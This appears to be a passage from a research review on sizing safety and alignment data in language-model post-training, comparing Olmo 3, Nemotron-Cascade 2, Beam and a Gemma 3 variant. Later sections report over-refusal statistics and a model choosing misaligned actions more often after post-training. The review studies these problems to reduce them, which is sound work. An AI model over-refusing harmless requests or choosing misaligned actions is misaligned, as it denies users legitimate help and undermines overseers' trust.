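Published allocations of safety data vary widely. Tice and colleagues used the instruction mixture from Olmo 3, in which 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations and 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs concern safety. Ettinger and colleagues list fewer safety examples for Olmo 3 Think, the version trained to reason before answering. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports about 4,000 safety examples out of more than 26 million fine-tuning examples. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives percentages for a model with 501 billion parameters.

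Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, added examples based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions to the post-training data for a version of Gemma 3 4B. The last two rows of the table count those examples instead of safety data.

| Model | Stage | Safety or value examples | All examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct mixture | Fine-tuning | 150,000 | 2.15 million | 7.0% |
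| Olmo 3 Instruct mixture | Preference tuning | 26,000 | 270,000 | 9.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2.27 million | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Preference tuning | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Fine-tuning | About 4,000 | About 26.6 million | 0.015% |
| Beam, alignment version | Fine-tuning | Not given | Not given | 1.6% |
| Beam, alignment version | Reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given | 5% |
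| Arabic-English Gemma 3 4B | Fine-tuning | 2,782 | 2.94 million | 0.09% |
| Arabic-English Gemma 3 4B | Preference tuning | 5,386 | 195,000 | 2.8% |

The Olmo 3 Instruct mixture has about 37 times as many safety examples as Nemotron-Cascade 2, and their share of the data is more than 450 times as large. This comparison doesn't show whether Nemotron-Cascade 2's 4,000 safety examples are enough, because its main results include no test of refusal.

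Developers give few reasons for the exact amounts of alignment data they use. Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3. To choose the mixture for Olmo 3 Think, they trained models on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and kept some of every category because each raised the score on at least one test. Adding safety data raised the average on nine tests of general ability from 39.2 to 40.9, which supports including it but doesn't explain why they settled on 89,642 examples.

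Other researchers choose a share and adjust the number to fit. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) removed non-English conversations from a fine-tuning mixture, then reduced two safety datasets to restore their original proportions. *GR-SAP* (2026) makes safety examples 10 percent of the fine-tuning data by default because this was enough to preserve safety in its experiments. Neither choice is evidence that a larger dataset needs the same share.

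Reflection AI gives a more specific reason for using little fine-tuning data. It trained one version of Beam for abilities and another for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, then trained the final model to imitate both. In the alignment version, a small number of examples introduced each behavior so that reinforcement learning could strengthen it. Reflection AI describes that process with the equation

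dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the fraction of responses that show the behavior, and L is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The advantage g measures how much better those responses score than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behavior present in 10 percent of responses therefore gains log-odds about nine times as fast as one present in 1 percent. A behavior that never appears can't grow, and one with no advantage stays at the frequency it had after fine-tuning.

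The number of fine-tuning examples needed thus depends on what reinforcement learning will reward. A related equation, with its constant fitted to one run, predicted how much each reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. But the equation only describes how one kind of training changes behavior, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many examples will produce a given π.

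The Gemma experiment shows that a small share can have a visible effect. On 150 new prompts, three experts preferred the model with the added fine-tuning examples in 51 percent of judgments and the model without them in 14 percent. Adding preference pairs made no significant further difference. The experts had led the teams that wrote the examples. They often disagreed about individual prompts, but each favored the trained model overall.

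Keeping alignment data at a fixed share of the fine-tuning set could be impractical when experts have to prepare it. Seven experts took about a year to prepare the two datasets. If the fine-tuning set grew tenfold, keeping the same share would take them about a decade at the same pace. Sencar and colleagues used only one dataset size, so they didn't test whether the original 2,782 examples would still be enough in a larger set.

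### What a raw count leaves out

Two sets with the same number of examples can differ greatly in how many situations they cover. With 150 safety examples, Pham and colleagues lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 27 to 23 percent by choosing them evenly across categories of harm instead of at random. The random result varied by several points between trials, so this benefit is uncertain.

Examples are also more useful when they correct something the model gets wrong. In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful prompts into those each model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. All three models became safer when trained on the prompts they had answered unsafely than when trained on the ones they already refused. A developer can therefore test the model first and use more of the budget on prompts it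 fails. The next model may fail on different prompts, which would make a set chosen this way somewhat less useful.

Repeating examples makes a model see them more often but adds no new situations. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how often to repeat a scarce set of 100 million tokens. The repeated set made up 80 percent of the training data and ordinary web text made up the rest, so a run with r passes over the scarce set used 125r million tokens in total.

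A model with 50 million parameters predicted new mathematical text better after 16 passes over a set of such text than after 8. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes worked better than 16. At 520 million, 8 passes beat 16 in all 12 paired comparisons while using half as many tokens. Some repetition still helped, since 4 passes did worse than 8. A repetition count that works for a small model can therefore be too high for a larger one.

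The experiment measured text prediction, not behavior, and alignment documents usually make up far less than 80 percent of the data. Its best counts of 8 to 12 passes at the largest size may therefore not apply to alignment data, but they are a reason to test the earlier example's 27 passes before relying on that number. Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to narrow the choice to three counts and then trying those on a larger model. On two other collections of text, the three counts chosen this way included the best of the seven they had initially tested.

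The length of each example matters when a developer budgets by tokens. In Beam's alignment version, safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the fine-tuning examples but only 0.18 percent of the tokens. Examples of answering or abstaining according to what the model knew made up 0.9 percent of the examples and 0.03 percent of the tokens. To give each behavior 1 percent of the tokens, Reflection AI would have needed about six times as many safety examples and more than 30 times as many examples of answering or abstaining.

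The number of examples is also hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and when in training the examples appear. In the DataRx experiments, a higher learning rate made models less safe but usually better at the task, so a developer who raises it to improve accuracy may need more safety data. Examples placed late in training may work only if the learning rate is still high enough.

### A procedure for setting the budget

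A developer should start by listing the wanted behaviors separately, because a total for "safety" can hide gaps. The 150,000 safety examples in the Olmo 3 mixture mostly concern misuse and toxic content, and hardly cover deception and seeking power, which Tice and colleagues tested. They think this may explain why their model trained on aligned documents chose misaligned actions slightly more often after post-training. Each behavior needs its own test, including cases where the model should not show it.

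The next step is to train on several numbers of examples, such as 0, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, while holding everything else constant. At least one number above zero should be too low to work. The tests must also be large enough to detect a difference. Menezes and colleagues could not tell whether 15 refusals out of 16 was really better than 14, so they tested their final model on 218 harmful requests. It refused 97 percent of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 94 to 99 percent.

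The developer should then repeat the experiment with about ten times as much other data. If N₁ examples are needed in a dataset of size D₁ and N₂ in one of size D₂, then

γ = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(D₂/D₁)

Suppose the model needs 300 examples in a set of 100,000 and 420 in a set of a million. Then γ is about 0.15, and a set of 27 million would need about 680. This estimate assumes that γ stays the same, and testing a third size would show whether γ is rising. The data added in these tests should also resemble the data the developer plans to add.

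Before increasing the budget, the developer should look for contrary examples in every stage of training. Removing a few hundred of them may cost less than adding enough good examples to outweigh them. For example, when Reflection AI prepared conversations for fine-tuning, it checked questions that required live data or tools the model didn't have. It removed responses in which the model had guessed instead of admitting what it didn't know. A search for harmful words would have missed these responses.

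Later training can strengthen or weaken a behavior, so the developer should run the same tests after every stage and base the budget on the final model. During reinforcement learning, Beam's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent relative to its earlier level, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. When Reflection AI combined the two versions, refusal fell by 4.4 percent and compliance rose by 9.9 percent. Olmo 3 Think 7B's safety score rose from 65.8 after fine-tuning to 67.7 after preference tuning and 70.7 after reinforcement learning, although the last stage had no separate category of safety data.

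The developer should stop adding examples when over-refusal or lost ability outweighs the gain. Suppose that increasing the number of refusal examples from 1,000 to 3,000 makes a model refuse 1 percentage point more of the harmful requests and 4 points more of the harmless ones that sound harmful. If users send 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that sound harmful, the model will refuse 10 more harmful requests and 400 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with biological weapons but not if they are for mild insults, so the stopping point should differ between behaviors.

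Northen and Wang used only a quarter of their corpus for their main results because they expected larger amounts to be harder to scale up and more likely to damage other abilities.

A stopping point found on a small model also needs checking on the full-sized one. When Reflection AI increased the alignment version of Beam from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same training data, over-refusal fell by nearly half, while the model's success on harmful requests fell by about 3 percent.
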